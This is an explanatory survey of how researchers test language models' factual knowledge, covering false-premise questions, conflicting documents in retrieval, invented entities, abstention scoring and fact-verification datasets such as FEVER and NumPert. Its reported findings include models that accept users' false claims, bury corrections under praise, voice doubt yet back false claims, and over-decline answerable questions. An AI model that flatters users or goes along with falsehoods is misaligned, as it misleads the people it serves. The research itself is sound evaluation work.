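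If a model is biased toward one answer, its accuracy also depends on the proportion of true statements in the test. An earlier test by Catalán Gris, Gerdes and a colleague used the same true syntax statements, but with two false versions of each. GPT-5.2 accepted 52% of the true statements in both tests, and rejected 87% of the false ones in the earlier test and 92.3% in the later one. Its accuracy was still higher in the earlier test, at 75%, because that test had twice as many false statements as true ones.

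### Probabilities that can't all be right

A tester with several versions of a claim can also find mistakes without knowing the truth. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that a certain composer was born in Vienna, and 0.7 to the claim that the same composer was born in London. Nobody is born in two cities, so the probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1, and at least one of them is too high wherever the composer was born. Someone who bet at these probabilities, paying 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the answer is Vienna and 70 cents for a similar ticket on London, would lose at least 50 cents.

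Probabilities are coherent only if those of mutually exclusive claims add up to at most 1 and those of a claim and its negation add up to exactly 1. "Born in London" is a false version of "born in Vienna" but not its negation, which is "not born in Vienna". The probabilities of the London and Vienna claims may add up to less than 1, because the composer may have been born elsewhere, such as in Salzburg.

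Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this with 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies (for example, one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). The answers depend on the texts supplied, so the test measures coherence and not parametric knowledge. They asked separately whether each label was right and whether it was not right, which gave 480 pairs of questions. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode turned off. For Qwen, they used both the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and the probabilities the model wrote out.

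| System | Mean distance of the sum from 1 | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |

Judged by its next-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. When it wrote out its probabilities, it was instead more likely to accept both, so the direction of a model's bias can depend on how the tester reads its answer. When the researchers asked about each of the three labels separately, the probabilities added up to an average of 1.14 for Jev and 0.71 for Qwen's next-token readout, rather than 1.

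A model that gives 0.9 to every false claim and 0.1 to its negation is perfectly coherent but badly calibrated. A calibration test can also miss incoherence, because errors on individual items can average out and testers usually ask each question in only one form. Sometimes the same fault shows up in both measures. Since exactly one of the three labels applies, their probabilities should average one third, so Jev's average of 0.38 was too high whichever labels were right.

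Results for one open model with its reasoning turned off may not carry over to stronger systems. Li and colleagues cite another experiment in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its complement added up to almost exactly 1. But *Latent Coherence* (2026) used a more demanding test and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Models also tended to be wrong on items where they were persistently incoherent, so a tester without the correct answers could use incoherence as a warning sign.

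### People, terms and events that don't exist

A model that knows the limits of its knowledge should recognise when it has never come across something. One way to test this is to replace a real name with an invented one. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, change "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" to ask about an invented novel called *Starlight Reverie*. The model should answer the first question and decline to answer the second.

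A tester can measure a model's abstention rate on questions it should decline and its over-abstention rate on questions it should answer. These rates work like the acceptance rates for true and false claims, so the tester could calculate $d'$ and $c$ from them. When Itai and colleagues altered the activations of the small model Qwen3-4B to make it decline more, it also became more likely to decline answerable questions, which looks at least partly like a shift in the criterion.

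In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger test, with 62,411 invented terms and entities. Their program recombines parts of real names, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", and discards any result that appears in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that 4.6% of the names in a sample did exist, but removing them didn't change the findings.

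When asked directly whether these things existed, six small open models failed to deny or question their existence 16.2% of the time on average. When asked what the names meant, they gave an answer 33.4% of the time. The difference was larger for the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, whose corresponding rates were 6.3% and 41.6% on a subset of terms. *Pushback in a Haystack* found the same weakness with false statements.

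A model that declined every question would score perfectly on invented names, so Jung and Gonen also asked about common real ones. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B declined most often when the names were invented, but they also tended to decline more often when the names were real. Part of their good performance may therefore come from general caution.

Invented names may help predict how often models decline to answer questions about rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rates for invented and rare names had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common names. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 replies in which a model had declined, and 11 of them still contained invented or incorrect information about something else.

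### Letting a model decline

A forced true-or-false test gives a model credit for lucky guesses. An accuracy of 71% could come from a model that knows 42% of the claims and guesses on the other 58%, getting half of those right. If the model can decline to answer, the tester may be able to tell knowledge from guessing, but only if the scoring makes declining worthwhile.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and declining scores 0. A model that is right with probability $q$ gains from answering when

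$$q-k(1-q)>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of $k=1$ point, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. It therefore never gains by declining a true-or-false question, because at least one of the two answers has a probability of 50% or more. With a penalty of 3 points, it should decline unless it is more than 75% sure. On open questions, even the best answer may have a probability well below 50%, so declining can be the better choice even with a penalty of 1.

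*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of this kind in a test of 6,000 open questions on 42 topics. The test belongs to Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means that a model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

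The most accurate models don't always guess the least, as measured by hallucination rate. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Grok 4 first for accuracy, but Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, while two versions of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rates, at 17% and 22%.

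These rates greatly affect the score. Suppose two models each answer half of the questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 60% and the other 20%. The first gets 30% of all the questions wrong and scores 20, while the second gets 10% wrong and scores 40. A test that counted only correct answers would rank them equal. But a low rate isn't enough for a high score, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0 and a score of 0.

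## False claims placed in the question or the context

A model that rejects a false claim when asked about it directly may still go along with the claim when a user takes it for granted. For example, it may correctly answer that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw when asked whether she was born in Vienna, but describe a Viennese curriculum when asked "What did Curie study at school in Vienna?" The second question tests whether the model resists a falsehood that it may recognise when asked directly.

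A false-premise question presupposes a false claim, as in the example about Curie's school. In a context conflict, the tester supplies a document that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, such as a biography altered to say Curie was born in Vienna, and then asks where she was born.

In both settings, a model may answer wrongly because it accepted the falsehood despite knowing the fact, or because it never knew the fact. To tell which, the tester has to check how the model answers when the falsehood is absent.

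### Counting only the facts the model knew

The tester first asks a plain question in a fresh conversation ("Where was Marie Curie born?") and keeps the fact only if the model gets it right. The tester then inserts the falsehood and asks again. If $K$ is the number of facts kept and $R$ is the number of those that the model still gets right, then

$$\text{susceptibility}=\frac{K-R}{K}$$

Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 facts:

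| | Right without the falsehood ($K$) | Of these, still right with it ($R$) | Other facts right with it | Total right with it | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 480 | 20 | 500 | 40% |
| Model B | 500 | 450 | 10 | 460 | 10% |

Model A gets more answers right than the other model when the falsehood is present, but only because it got more right without it. Adding the falsehood makes Model A lose four times as large a share of its correct answers.

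To measure what a model knows, a test has to ask the plain question before the model sees the false claim. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds documents and a model answers from them. It asks for the model's own answer while the document is already visible, and concedes that this doesn't measure what the model knows independently of the context.

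Lucky guesses are a bigger problem, especially with true-or-false verdicts. Suppose a model knows 400 of 1,000 facts and guesses the other 600, getting 300 of them right, so that it seems to know 700. If it guesses afresh the next time, it will get about 150 of those 300 wrong, and its measured susceptibility will be 21% (150 of 700) even if the falsehood had no effect. Asking the plain question several times and keeping only consistent answers reduces this error. Repeating the question later without the falsehood shows how many answers change anyway.

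An irrelevant document can also change a model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models abandoned their trained answers in over 60% of cases after reading a passage, even when the passage was irrelevant. A test with altered documents therefore needs irrelevant ones for comparison. A test with false premises also needs questions with true premises, such as "What did Curie study at school in Warsaw?", to detect models that object to every premise.

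### Questions with false premises

*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, from August 2026, comes close to the ideal design. It asked two small, older models four kinds of question built from the same facts. A complex question contains several errors.

| Accuracy | Correct question | Contradictory premise | False premise | Complex error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 45% | 15% | 25% |
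| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 32% | 16% | 19% |

These figures set a lower limit on susceptibility to false premises. Qwen answered 75 of every 100 correct questions correctly, but only 15 of every 100 versions with a false premise. Even if all 15 were among the 75 facts it had got right before, it failed on the other 60, so its failure rate on those facts was at least 80%. The same calculation gives at least 74% for Llama. Contradictory premises reduced accuracy less, presumably because a model can detect the conflict within the question.

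A model that stops giving the right answer when a question contains a false premise hasn't necessarily believed the premise. A response counts as accurate only if it contains the true answer, so a model that only points out the error gets no credit. For this reason, *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* also reports a misleading rate, the share of faulty questions on which the model accepts the error or ignores it and answers wrongly. On the paper's own dataset, MisFactQA, the rate was 51.5% for Qwen and 57.5% for Llama. The rate includes questions about facts the model didn't know.

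Ignorance probably explains only a small part of it, though. Llama's misleading rate fell to 10.9% when a sequence of prompts had it split the question into separate claims, check each one and plan a correction. The prompts didn't change the model's weights, so Llama must already have had the knowledge to correct most of the errors, unless it was just objecting more often. The misleading rate can't rule that out, because it covers only faulty questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses a similar procedure, in which a model lists a question's presuppositions and then labels them true or false. Its subtitle warns that weak checking of this kind makes general question answering worse.

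*MultiHoax* (2025) makes the false premise harder to find by requiring two steps of reasoning. One question asks who won the 125 kg freestyle wrestling title for Iran at the Olympics where Zahra Nemati first served as the country's flag bearer. The model has to identify these as the 2016 Rio Games and then recognize that no Iranian won that event. The options are "I do not know", which counts as correct, and the names of three real Iranian wrestlers, including Hassan Yazdani, who won gold at 74 kg in Rio.

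Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted the questions from Wikipedia articles. A reviewer chose ten for each combination of seven countries and ten subjects, often adding the falsehood by hand, and a second reviewer checked all 700. Whenever a model answered "I do not know", the testers asked it whether it lacked the knowledge or thought the question contained false information.

| Model (tested February 2025) | Chose "I do not know" | Said the question was false |
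|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 5% | 6% |

The last column is presumably a share of the "I do not know" answers, in which case Claude identified the false premise in only about 11% of all questions, GPT-4o in about 6%, and Llama in almost none. It can't be a share of all 700 questions, because for GPT-4o and DeepSeek it is larger than the share of questions that reached this step.

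These numbers probably make the models look worse than they were. A model that knows nobody won the medal has little reason to choose "I do not know", and the instructions allowed it to answer only with the number of an option. When the testers also let models write a short explanation, Claude's score was still 46%, but Gemini's fell to 18%. More importantly, *MultiHoax* doesn't first check whether a model knows who won the 125 kg event. A model that doesn't know fails in the same way as one that knows but accepts the false claim anyway, so the scores don't measure susceptibility to false claims.

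Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, varied how strongly the user seems to believe a claim. They took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, some true, some false and a few mixed. Each claim appeared in five requests, ranging from a neutral question to one that mentions supporting evidence to a demand for an article with citations. They used a language model to judge whether each reply agreed with the claim.

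Even models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five levels, and 37% to 70% when the demands were strongest. The test included GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

Because the test includes true claims, it can show whether a model has become better at judging claims or just disagrees more often. With reasoning turned on, the share of false claims that Qwen 3 8B handled correctly rose from 54.7% to 67.2%, but its score on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. Much of its apparent improvement may therefore come from disagreeing more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claims, and by far more on the true ones.

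The demands for articles are also ambiguous. Someone who asks for a report supporting a claim may want a one-sided text, perhaps for a debate, and a model that writes one hasn't necessarily been fooled. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two of the models supported false claims, and found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning behind 57% of them. This suggests that some of the models had doubts but supported the claims anyway, although expressing uncertainty about a claim is very different from knowing that it is false.

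### Objections that readers miss

*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) also looks at how a model objects and whether people notice. Its experiments used a sample of 895 true and 2,685 false statements, made from 179 exam questions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The supposed student or professor attributed the false statement to sources of varying authority. The student might cite a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet, while the professor might cite their own research or a colleague. Models objected less when the statement was attributed to a textbook than when the same statement was attributed to a friend.

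The gap between direct questions and these requests is a difference between two overall rates, so it gives only a range for the susceptibility. Suppose a model objects to 90 of 100 false statements when asked directly (an invented figure) and to 65 in the requests. In the requests, it then failed to object to at least 25 of the 90 it had recognised, or 28%. If the 65 include all ten it missed when asked directly, it failed to object to 35 of the 90, or 39%.

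Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled the phrases in each reply as explicit refutation, indirect pushback, praise or confirmation. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back contained an explicit refutation. Of all the replies to the requests, 29.4% mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually with the praise or confirmation first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share was 60.1%. The labels cover only phrases that comment on the statement, such as "this is a misconception". A reply that gave the correct fact without mentioning the user's error would not count as pushback, so the share of statements that models corrected may be somewhat higher than the 65.3% pushback rate.

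*Pushback in a Haystack* tested whether such replies correct readers' beliefs by asking 300 people recruited online, 100 each for English, German and Chinese, to rate the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. After explicit refutation, English speakers still called the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of cases, compared with 28.7% after indirect pushback. The replies to such requests averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained any pushback.

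Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only replies that began with affirmation and then pushed back indirectly had a significant effect. This is weak evidence of a cultural difference, because only about 25 Chinese speakers read each kind of reply, and the statements differed between languages.

When the testers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute", models objected to false claims more often, and in English some objected as often as when asked directly. As with the longer sequence of prompts for MisFactQA, this suggests that the models had the knowledge but weren't using it. In some cases, the models also objected more often to true statements.

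### Documents that contradict the model

Research on context conflicts began with simple substitutions. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced the answer with another name. According to Jeripity Venkata, the models still gave their trained answer about 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead used fluent passages written to support a false answer. Models given only such a passage gave the false answer about 96% of the time.

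Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence. If a program changes "Warsaw" to "Vienna" in a biography of Curie but leaves the sentences about her Polish schooling under Russian rule, the passage becomes inconsistent, which may make a model less likely to rely on it. A passage written from scratch to fit Vienna does not have this inconsistency. The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used models from different periods, so coherence may not explain the whole difference.

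Jeripity Venkata's experiment asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. One sentence before the question confidently stated a wrong answer of the right type. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer and the user then said that a new source contradicted it, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

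In this second version, models resisted false claims more often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false claim on 84.6% of questions about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 53.8% of those about the subjects with the most. But judging from the number of calls to the models, the test seems to have kept nearly every question, even if the model had first answered it incorrectly. For an obscure film, the first answer may have been a guess, and it is sensible to drop a guess when a source contradicts it. The difference between famous and obscure subjects may therefore be partly due to what the models knew.

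Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They asked seven models to judge claims from fact-checking sources without any evidence. For claims a model had judged correctly, they then supplied altered evidence and measured the persistence rate, the share it still judged correctly (1 minus susceptibility). For claims it had judged wrongly, they supplied accurate evidence and measured the correction rate, the share it then judged correctly. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracies they report before and after the evidence.

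| Model | Right without evidence | Persistence rate | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 70% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 55% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 51% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.7% | 62% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.5% | 40% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.3% | 31% | 34% |

The results for Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 show why the conditional measure is useful. Each model judged about 45% of all claims correctly both before and after seeing altered evidence. But Qwen changed 49% of its initially correct verdicts after seeing that evidence, while DeepSeek changed only 30%.

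The persistence and correction rates add up to 100% both for a model that never changes its verdict (100% and 0%) and for one that always follows the document (0% and 100%). In both cases, the quality of the evidence makes no difference to whether the model changes its verdict. For four of the seven models, the sum is below 100%, which means that false evidence changed their correct verdicts more often than true evidence changed their wrong ones.

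Mistral's persistence rate deserves little trust because its accuracy without evidence, 14.7%, is far below chance, which suggests a strong bias or a problem with the format. Sun and colleagues also separated claims that a model judged the same way every time from those on which its verdict varied. This removes many lucky guesses, but a model that always answers "refute" is also consistent, and 86% of Mistral's consistent correct verdicts were refutations.

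GPT-4o altered the evidence either by replacing names and other key details or by writing a new text that contradicted the original's meaning. Most models were less easily misled by the replaced details, which fits the explanation based on coherence. In one example, Russian forces cross from Germany into Cherkasy Oblast, a Ukrainian region that the text places in Poland. A model can identify this as implausible without any knowledge of the particular event.

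Three people independently checked 100 of the altered documents. By majority vote, 95% were still about the claim, 91% contained the intended conflict, 88% pointed towards the wrong verdict, and 92% were fluent and free of obvious flaws. The 12% that didn't point towards the wrong verdict may have inflated the scores, because a model could keep its correct verdict on them without being tested by misleading evidence. If the models stayed right on all of that 12%, DeepSeek's persistence on the other documents would be about 66% instead of 70%, and Llama's about 21% instead of 31%.

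### When following the document is right

When a document contradicts a model's knowledge, the model may be right to follow the document. Someone who asks what is in a contract or a novel wants the answer from the text. A document may also be more recent than the model's training data. Following the document is an error only if the task calls for the true answer and the document is wrong.

Benchmarks therefore score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Chu and colleagues, whose altered table gives London as the capital of France, mark a model wrong if it answers from memory. They also compare its reasoning steps with the altered chain of facts, so a model can't get full credit by reaching the expected answer some other way. Sun and colleagues mark a model wrong if it follows the altered evidence. Their persistence rate makes sense only if the task is clearly to judge the claim against real-world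 facts, because a fact-checker asked to report what the evidence supports should follow that evidence.

The clearest solution is to say in the prompt which source the model should use. Jeripity Venkata gave models the same questions and false sentences with two instructions, either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge. When told to use the document, the models followed it nearly 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave the document's answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A model near 6% can clearly set the document aside when asked, but a model near 71% either mostly can't or doesn't know the answers. To find out which, a tester would have to keep only the facts that the model knew.

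Sun and colleagues also tested whether models change their answers when they should. They collected 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, too recent for the models' training data, kept those the models misjudged without evidence, and then supplied accurate evidence. Llama 3 8B, which had yielded to false evidence more than any other model, accepted 97% of these claims, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 26%. But because every claim was true, a model that answered "support" whenever it was given a document would have scored 100%.

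## Fact-verification datasets built from altered claims

In fact verification, a model receives a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The correct answer depends only on the evidence, even if the evidence is wrong, so the task measures how well a model reads rather than what it knows.

Asking models to judge the same claims without the evidence gives a rough test of parametric knowledge. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, using Japanese claims taken from language models' answers to questions about rumours on social media rather than claims made by alteration. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each of the three labels and averages those scores. Random guessing would get 0.313. Without evidence, four open models scored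 between 0.44 and 0.49, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. When given the passage that settled each claim, all six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77.

The labels don't quite suit the test without evidence, which Niwa and colleagues say measures what a model already knows. For 32% of the claims, the correct label is "not enough information", which means the annotators couldn't settle the claim from the web pages they had. Such claims may still be true or false, so a tester who wants to measure knowledge should drop them.

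A model given evidence may not rely on it. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer containing the claim, the share of claims that the open model LLM-jp-4 labelled "supported" rose from 54% to 93%, even though the model still had the passage needed to judge each claim.

### FEVER's six mutations

The best-known dataset of this kind is FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018). It has 185,445 claims. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short claims, each containing a single fact. They then altered these claims in six ways, which Thorne and colleagues call mutations. The annotators' guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK":

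| Mutation | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | still true |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | false |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France | false if only one answer is possible |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | unrelated to the original, so true or false |
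| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London | true or false |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU | still true |

Only the negation in this example is false, because Obama did visit France, attend the dinner and make a state visit to Britain. As with triples, substitution works much better on facts with a single answer, such as a place of birth.

Because a mutation doesn't determine whether a claim is true, annotators labelled every claim in a separate step, without seeing the sentence it came from. They labelled about 50% of the claims as supported, 23% as refuted and 26% as lacking enough information. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset that adds tables to the evidence, also links the "refuted" label to negation and entity substitution.

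The annotators had to judge each claim cautiously, using only Wikipedia. The claim "Shakira is Canadian" counts as lacking enough information, even though Wikipedia calls her Colombian, because a person can have two nationalities. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples, only four had the wrong label under these rules.

Human annotators wrote all of FEVER's mutations. Most found it hard to negate a claim without adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues changed the annotation software to highlight the word and discourage its use. Such habits may help a classifier that is given only the claim, and one such classifier scores well above chance on FEVER.

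FEVER doesn't pair each altered claim with its original. *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021) released the originals, so a tester can recover the pairs and compare the likelihoods of the two versions, keeping only pairs in which the altered version is refuted.

### HoVer's automatic substitutions

Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) automated part of the process in *HOVER*. Its 26,171 claims are harder to check than most of FEVER's because the evidence is spread over two to four Wikipedia articles. Two of its mutations use a program:

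- **Word replacement.** The program hides a word that is neither a name nor a function word such as "the", and BERT predicts a replacement. Jiang and colleagues did this because people tended to choose from a small set of words.
- **Entity substitution.** The program picks a name and replaces it with another of the same type from eight related articles that aren't part of the evidence.

People still wrote the negations and the more general or specific versions. They also checked the claims BERT generated, and only 500 passed, making up less than 2% of the dataset.

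The labels caused more problems than the mutations. In a check of 100 claims, a new annotator agreed with the original label only 63% of the time. Merging "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported" raised agreement to 90%, so HoVer uses the merged label. One of the difficult claims was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence mentioned only a film by Christopher Nolan, described as English, and Jiang and colleagues point out that Bale could have made another film that year. He did star in another, *The Fighter*, directed by the American David O. Russell. A tester who treated HoVer's "not supported" claims as false would penalise a model for correctly judging this one true.

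A BERT model trained on HoVer was right 81.2% of the time when given all the evidence and 63.7% when given none, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy without evidence may reflect facts that BERT had learned, clues in the wording of the claims, or both.

### VitaminC: one claim, two passages

If one passage supports a claim and another refutes it, a model can't judge the claim correctly against both passages by relying on memory or the claim's wording. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) used this idea in *Get Your Vitamin C!* to build VitaminC, a dataset that takes most of its passages from Wikipedia edits.

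Annotators looked at about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. For each factual edit, other annotators wrote two claims where possible, one that fits only the old sentence and one that fits only the new one. For example, one edit raised total sales of the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that it sold fewer than 5 million agrees with the old sentence and contradicts the new one. The annotators avoided copying exact figures where they could, so that a model couldn't judge the claims just by matching numbers.

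Real edits mostly concern facts that change often or attract corrections, such as statistics, so Schuster and colleagues added invented edits based on FEVER. Annotators took a false claim and the sentence that refutes it, then rewrote the sentence to support the claim, altering the evidence instead of the claim as is usual. The full dataset has about 489,000 claim-passage pairs, a third of them with invented edits.

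A model can score well on FEVER while making little use of the evidence. Schuster and colleagues trained ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, on FEVER. It was 95% accurate on FEVER's own examples, but when they replaced the evidence passage with a contrasting one, it changed its verdict on only 56% of claims. After training on VitaminC as well, it changed its verdict on 86%, and its accuracy on FEVER fell by less than a percentage point.

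### NumPert: changing the numbers

Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested newer models in *NumPert* by altering only the numbers in a claim. They used 260 true and 604 false claims from fact-checking sites, each with its evidence. Label-preserving alterations should keep a true claim true, while label-flipping alterations should make it false. A program made the changes, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

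| Alteration | Label-preserving example | Label-flipping example | Flipped claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | "12" to "twelve" | "12" to "fifteen" | 213 |
| Approximation | "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars" | to "about 1200 dollars" | 170 |
| Range | "25 percent" to "between 20 and 30 percent" | to "between 30 and 40 percent" | 188 |
| Random replacement | none | "100,000" to "423,823" | 213 |
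| Negative number | none | "4%" to "-4%" | 51 |
| Masking | none | "100,000" to a row of hash signs | 213 |

The next table gives results for prompts without worked examples. The first column of figures shows the percentage of original true claims each model accepted, and the others show the percentages of label-flipping versions it rejected. An "R" marks models that reasoned before answering.

| Model | Originals accepted | Words | Approx. | Range | Random | Negative | Masked |
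|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 69 | 88 | 82 | 91 | 63 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82 | 56 | 89 | 82 | 89 | 39 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (R) | 87 | 69 | 85 | 87 | 85 | 32 | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B | 84 | 59 | 78 | 80 | 85 | 43 | 16 |
| Qwen3 32B (R) | 86 | 78 | 89 | 88 | 88 | 34 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | 73 | 89 | 91 | 91 | 47 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 57 | 68 | 75 | 79 | 25 | 11 |
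| GPT-5 (R) | 76 | 86 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 33 | 20 |
| o3 (R) | 76 | 85 | 89 | 91 | 89 | 25 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 84 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 55 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (R) | 72 | 83 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 59 | 17 |

Aarnes and Setty report the difference between the first column and each of the others as a drop or a gain. In their abstract, they mention drops of up to 62% for proprietary models, but GPT-4o mini's drop on masked numbers is 74 points. The largest drop in the paper is 83 points, for Llama 3.3 on masked numbers when the prompt included two ordinary worked examples.

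The masked claims are a weak test, however. "Wembley Stadium has a seating capacity of ######" is incomplete rather than false, so "not enough information" would be a better label than "false". The models often treated the hash signs as a blank and filled it in from the evidence, which is reasonable. With negative numbers, they often treated the minus sign as a typing error. That is a failure if the claim gives inflation as -2.9% and the evidence gives it as 2.9%, but there were only 51 such claims.

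Numbers in words are probably the best test of careful reading, because the program raised the value by just 10%. GPT-4o mini accepted 43% of these false versions and GPT-5 accepted 14%. Even here, the right answer can be debatable. In one altered claim, some states get more than $330,000 per Covid case, while the figure in the evidence is $300,000. Gemini called this claim essentially true.

The reported drops and gains also reflect both careful reading and bias towards one answer. GPT-5's apparent 16-point gain on ranges comes from comparing its acceptance of true claims with its rejection of false ones, so any bias towards answering "false" looks like a gain. The label-preserving versions, whose ranges include the right number, allow a fairer comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning rejected 93% of the ranges that left out the right number, but also 56% of those that included it.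 GPT-5 rejected 92% of the wrong ranges and only 27% of the right ones, so it was much better at telling them apart.

Rounding caused a similar problem. When Aarnes and Setty replaced exact numbers with correct approximations, Gemini's acceptance of true claims fell from 83% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 69%. Writing the same number in words had little effect. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to check claims made from tables. Llama also labeled claims false because of rounding until the researchers changed the prompt to allow rounded numbers.

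Aarnes and Setty also tried a prompt with six example claims, one for each alteration, all labelled false. Qwen3 without reasoning then rejected 68% of the masked claims, up from 16%, and still accepted 79% of the original true claims, down from 84%. It had mostly learned to label claims with hidden numbers false. Gemini with reasoning rejected 88% of the claims with negative numbers, up from 59%, but it accepted only 63% of the original claims, down from 72%, so some of its improvement came from labelling more claims false in general.

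Altering claims that were already false made little difference. The larger models still rejected at least 85% of them in every condition. This isn't strong evidence that the models used the numbers, since such a claim may be false for reasons unrelated to its numbers.

Qwen3 reasoned at greater length when its verdict was wrong, using about 876 tokens on average, compared with 397 when it was right. Aarnes and Setty attribute the errors to overthinking, though harder claims might cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. In one case Qwen3 wrote nearly 7,000 tokens and repeated the number in the evidence 198 times.

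### Altered answers as tests of automatic judges

Researchers often use one language model to judge the factual accuracy of another's answers. Altered answers can test such a judge because the tester knows which version is worse. *Can We Trust the Judges?*, by researchers at the French institute EURECOM, does this with 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with a correct answer and four increasingly false versions of it. A good judge should score the correct answer highest and each falser version lower than the one before.

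The researchers tested two kinds of judge. The first is an open model that reads the answer and a correct reference answer, then gives a score. The second is a pipeline that splits both texts into single claims and checks how many agree. They tested two pipelines. One was RAGAS, a widely used tool, which they ran on GPT-4o mini. The other was a cheaper version in which an open model splits the text and a small inference model compares the claims.

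| Judge | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models scoring directly | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B with inference model | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with inference model | −0.83 | −0.94 |

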